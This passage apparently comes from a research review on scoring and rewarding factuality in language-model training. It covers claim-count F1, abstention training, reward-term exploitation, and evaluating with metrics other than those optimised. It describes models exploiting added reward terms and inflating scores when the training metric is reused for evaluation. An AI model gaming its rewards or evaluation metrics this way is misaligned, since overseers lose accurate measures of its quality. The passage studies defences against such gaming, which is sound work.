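A score that includes the number of true claims can make the same methods look worse. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to score long answers, combining precision with S / K, where S is the number of true claims and K is the number expected for that kind of question. S / K is capped at 1. If K is 20, a five-claim answer with no errors has a precision of 1 but an F1 of only 0.40, while an answer with 18 true claims out of 25 has an F1 of 0.80.

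On this score, Qwen3 8B started at 65.6 and fell to 30.2 after it was trained to abstain when unsure. Training with the two rewards in the last table left its score almost unchanged, at 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. A drop in true claims probably offset the drop in errors. Both rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.5 to about 68.

Luo and colleagues got better results by training models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. Qwen3 8B reached an F1 of 70.6 this way. However, they used VeriScore both to make the training labels and to calculate F1, so the result may be inflated in the way Pombal and colleagues describe.

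F1 also counts true claims regardless of their importance. Twenty trivial but true claims would score 1.00 in the example above, so F1 needs a filter like Core or a separate test of relevance.

### Checks that the training did not use

Adding more terms to a reward has become a common defence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for general quality, another for correct format and a penalty for length. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each new term gives a model something else to exploit, as happened with the reward for detail. As a remedy for rewards that add up scores for separate reasoning steps, it describes using the lowest score instead of the sum. The same change in a sentence-based faithfulness metric such as SummaC would stop empty phrases or copied sentences from raising the score of a text that contains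 an error.

Another defence is to evaluate a system with a different metric from the one used to train it or choose its outputs. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) chooses translations with one reference-free metric, then evaluates them with five reference-based metrics and, for English to Japanese, human raters. Roit and colleagues similarly evaluated summaries with Q², which they had not used in training, and their light-penalty version's score also rose, from 41 to 55.

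A second metric helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with BLEURT, a different trained metric, also inflated COMET scores, though by less than choosing with COMET itself. Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict one metric's score from several others, using translations by systems that did not optimise for that metric, and replaces the suspect scores with its predictions. On translations with human ratings, MintAdjust ranked both systems and single translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. Nobody appears to have tested it on faithfulness scores.

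Human ratings avoid the problem of metrics making the same mistakes, but studies of factuality rewards often omit them. Xilun Chen and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation but did not have people check the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from the original model and 100 from the trained one would cost $800.
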